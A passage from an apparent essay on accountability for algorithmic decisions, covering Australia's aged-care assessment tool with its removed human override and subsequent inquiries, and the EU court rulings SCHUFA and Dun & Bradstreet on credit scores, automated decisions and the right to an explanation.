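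The department repeated Rae's phrase to the press and added that the algorithm relied on assessors documenting their advice first. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to mean that any bad result was the assessor's fault. That reading is harsh, since calling staff "critical" doesn't accuse them of anything. Still, the arrangement makes assessors the people Elish would expect to be blamed, because they sit in the applicant's living room and deliver the result but cannot change it. As Ryan pointed out, an assessor can enter everything correctly and still get the wrong level.

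Senator David Pocock asked at the hearing what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, answered that the delegate checked that the assessor had completed the tool properly. "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor," she said. The assessor's decision was to run it and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. By her account, nobody who meets the applicant decides how much help she should get. Houston's school district, by contrast, had argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore a teacher's score.

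### Why the government wanted less discretion

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the senators that the old system often gave people with similar needs "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, between 20 and 25 per cent of the old home care packages were at the highest of four levels, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. People had also built up $4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as evidence that some had received more than they needed.

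These are good reasons to want a common standard. An old woman in one state should not get half as much help as her twin in another because her assessor is stricter. Meehl and Dawes would expect a fixed rule to remove much of that inconsistency. Money is also limited, so a generous assessor's clients may be getting help that other people need more. Research on bail supports the government too, since most of the judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

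The figures are weaker evidence than Pugh suggested. Some jurisdictions may have older or frailer applicants, and identical shares at the highest level would then be unfair. Unspent money may mean that a person could not find a nurse or afford the fees. The bail researchers could also check whether a released defendant came back to court, but no later event shows that somebody was "really" a level 4. Anyone testing the tool first has to decide what to measure, such as agreement with a panel of clinicians or the number of people who end up in hospital.

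Critics suspected that the real aim was to save money. The National Aged Care Alliance, a coalition of 43 organisations, argued before the launch that much of the new design existed to control spending. Rae denied this in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) and said investment in aged care had risen by more than 40 per cent under his government. Ministers settled the matter in a budget, but that is weak evidence of a motive to save money, since they settle most expensive programmes that way. Both sides could be right, because a tool can hold down the cost of each person's care while total spending rises.

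Even if the government was right to want consistency, that alone did not justify ruling out an override. An override reduces errors if assessors can tell right results from wrong ones well enough to correct more than they spoil. Suppose the tool assigns the wrong level to 100 of every 1,000 people. If assessors correct 60 of these results but spoil 50 that were right, 90 people end up with the wrong level. If they spoil 80 instead, 120 people do.

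The government could have tested which of these was closer to the truth by letting assessors override the tool, making them write down why, and having a second clinician judge a sample of cases without knowing who or what had set the level. Assessors were already asked for a reason whenever they overrode the tool. If many had given similar reasons, the department could also have seen where its algorithm was going wrong. Instead, the department monitored overrides so that it could discourage the ones that broke the new guidance. At the hearing, its officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

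### What a year of protest changed

An applicant who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Pugh told the senators that about 800 people had asked for an internal review since the launch. The department had finished 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13 per cent. The low rate might mean that the tool is usually right, or that the reviewers were applying the same section 81-10 and so could correct a wrong answer on the form but not a wrong level that followed from correct answers.

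Institutions with more power than an individual applicant soon took up the complaints. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an investigation in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners called for human oversight and accessible review. Outside government, Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* argued more bluntly that an algorithm "designed by public servants" was now making the decision.

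In June, Rae still thought the tool was a significant improvement on the old system, but he said he was "not satisfied" with how it set priorities and gave the department three months to review that part. When a presenter asked him why nobody could override a refusal, he began by explaining why the government had reformed assessments (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth*, 2026).

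The department made a smaller change on 29 June. Until then, the system locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it, even if someone later noticed a mistake. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes training materials that explain how a delegate could send an assessment back for the assessor to amend, then see both the old and new results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround" that would spare the department from admitting a problem.

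Editing helps if the assessor has mistyped an answer or left something out, but it does nothing for a woman whose answers were right, unless her assessor is willing to misstate them. He might describe her balance as slightly worse than it is because he knows this will lift her to level 4. The record would then show that her balance was worse than he first thought. An override with a written reason would be more honest, because the record would show that a clinician disagreed with the algorithm and why.

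The opposition's health spokesperson, Anne Ruston, wanted to restore the override by law. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that her bill passed the Senate in mid-2026, although the governing Labor Party opposed it, and that Rae promised the government would design its own human oversight. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee a human review. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accused the government of then blocking the bill in the lower house. The partner of the person who started it has a brain tumour and went from level 3 of four under the old system to level 3 of eight under the new one.

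According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers lead to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations that the Royal Commission made after Robodebt. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and the other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

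The Ombudsman warned that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both descriptions were accurate in a sense, because experts could have examined the equations if the department had handed them over, but the people being scored couldn't see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outsiders could reproduce anyone's result.

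The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or count how many were wrong. So after a year of complaints, nobody had published a reliable error rate, and critics who call the results "blatantly wrong" are relying on individual cases. Those cases still matter, because a delegate who can see that a result is absurd does not need a national error rate to know that it should change.

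The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee's interim report also called for clinicians to be able to override the tool. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the law changed immediately, and warns that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

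At the start of December 2026, assessors still could not change a level. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, which should report in the first half of that year.

### Did the algorithm hide anyone?

Human choices determined the results in Australia. Officials wrote the layers, chose the weights and set the budgets, and the government forbade anyone to depart from them. Nobody involved seriously denied this, and the department cited the section of the Rules that contained much of the method.

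There is little evidence that the word "algorithm" hid these choices. As at Stanford, secrecy mattered more than the name, because the department did not publish its equations. The look of mathematics does not seem to have persuaded people either, since assessors, providers and the families of people who had lost care were complaining within weeks.

The case better supports the claim that the people who made the choices answered for less. When senators asked who had removed the override, Pugh said the decision was "made by government". He gave the government's reasons, so officials accounted for the policy in general terms, much as Rubel's "democratic chair" would account for setting up her committee. But no one had the power to defend or change an individual applicant's level. The assessor had to accept the tool's result, and the delegate had to follow the Rules. The minister could change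 the Rules but did not decide individual cases. In the Loomis case, by contrast, the higher court at least required the judge to give reasons of his own.

The government could have removed everyone's discretion without a computer, by printing a table in a regulation. Parliaments routinely do this with pensions, and few people think it sinister that a clerk can't raise a pension for someone who seems deserving. But anyone can look up the pension rate and check it, whereas until October 2026 an applicant for home care couldn't check her result. Her circumstances are also harder to reduce to a table than her age.

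### When a credit score is itself the decision

In Australia, staff blamed the rules and officials cited a government decision, but all worked within one public system. With credit scores, two separate companies can each tell the applicant to ask the other. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will pay her debts and sells the result to banks and shops. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how it weighed them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information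 and its customers made the decisions.

The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that calculating a score is not yet a decision.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated. On the effect, the Court relied on the German court's statement that banks refuse a loan in almost every case when a consumer's score is too low. It concluded that the agency's calculation is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

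Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in the law's protection. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have counted as having decided anything. She could have asked the bank, but the bank would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Houston's teachers had the same problem when their school district could not inspect the software it had bought. Under the ruling, the company that knows how the score works has to answer for it.

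A score that counts as a decision can still be legal. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Germany's law on credit scoring was a valid authorisation.

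The weak point is the phrase "draws strongly", because the Court didn't say how strongly, and an applicant has no way of finding out how her bank uses a score. A bank that rejects 98 per cent of people below a threshold presumably draws strongly on the score. Another bank might reject only 60 per cent, after also looking at income and savings, and its lawyers could plausibly argue that the score was just one factor. An agency could also encourage its customers to state in their procedures that staff always consider other information, whether or not staff have time to.

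### A formula is not an explanation

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person scored can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not be relied on to pay. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The company appealed, and in 2019 a federal court held that it had not told her enough. When CK tried to have that judgment enforced, the city authorities in Vienna decided that the company had already met its obligation, although it had given her nothing more. The Viennese court that heard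 her next appeal noticed that the information she did have pointed to very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with refusing her a contract at ten euros a month.

The Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company must give this explanation concisely and in a form she can understand. A complicated mathematical formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, since few people could find in it the reason for their own refusal. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that its calculations are too complex to explain.

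The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Binns and colleagues tested this "sensitivity" style of explanation. If the delivery firm told its applicant that a shorter gap would have got her an interview, she could reply that she spent those months caring for a parent, or that the firm had the dates wrong.

An explanation like that is useful to her but not to an auditor, who needs the formula, as Corinth and Veuger did to find the error in the American tariffs. An institution that provides either the explanation or the formula may still owe the other. The Australian department's October publication was aimed mostly at experts and would not tell a woman at level 3 what had kept her from level 4.

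Explanations of this kind are also easy to get wrong, or to fake. A company could tell CK that a slightly longer address history would have helped when the real reason was her age, and she couldn't check this by herself. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation illegal, but somebody has to inspect the system to catch it.

The Court provided for that in its ruling on trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a country cannot decide the question in advance for every case. The judge in Houston, by contrast, was willing to let SAS keep its secrets.

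### What a scored person can now demand

An EU resident refused credit because of an automated score can now make several demands, provided the lender relied on it heavily:

- from the scoring company, the data it used about her and an understandable explanation of how they produced her score
- a person who will reconsider the result, if the company relies on a contract or her consent
- a chance to give her side and contest the decision
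- if the company pleads secrecy, a ruling on that plea by an authority or a court

She cannot demand a favourable score, nor can she demand sensible criteria if the ones the agency uses are lawful and accurate. The ruling also came more than five years after CK had won in the federal court, in a dispute over a phone contract. Most people who are refused a loan will go to another bank rather than wait that long for an explanation.

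The person who reconsiders the decision must be able to change it. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to alter the result. The delivery firm's junior manager would have the authority but, with ten seconds per application, hardly any chance to use it. Australia's delegates had more time but no authority to change the result, so by this standard their approval would not count as human involvement, and the funding levels would probably be automated decisions. An EU country could still authorise such a tool by law, but the law would have to include suitable safeguards, and a reviewer who had to repeat the tool's answer would be a poor safeguard.

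In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make such decisions easier to justify but leave the right to an explanation in place. SCHUFA announced a simpler score in 2025, based on twelve criteria that consumers would be able to look up, which suggests that it can explain its scoring more clearly than it once said it could.

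The EU's AI Act of 2024 also contains a right to an explanation, which will apply once the Act's rules for high-risk systems do. The right covers decisions about credit, jobs and public benefits that people make with the help of an AI system, so an institution could not avoid it by adding a human reviewer. But the system has to count as AI, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR covers any automated processing, including a points formula like the delivery firm's. A European department with a tool like Australia's, partly written into regulations and partly fitted to data, would therefore have a legal reason to insist that it was "an algorithm" and not "AI".
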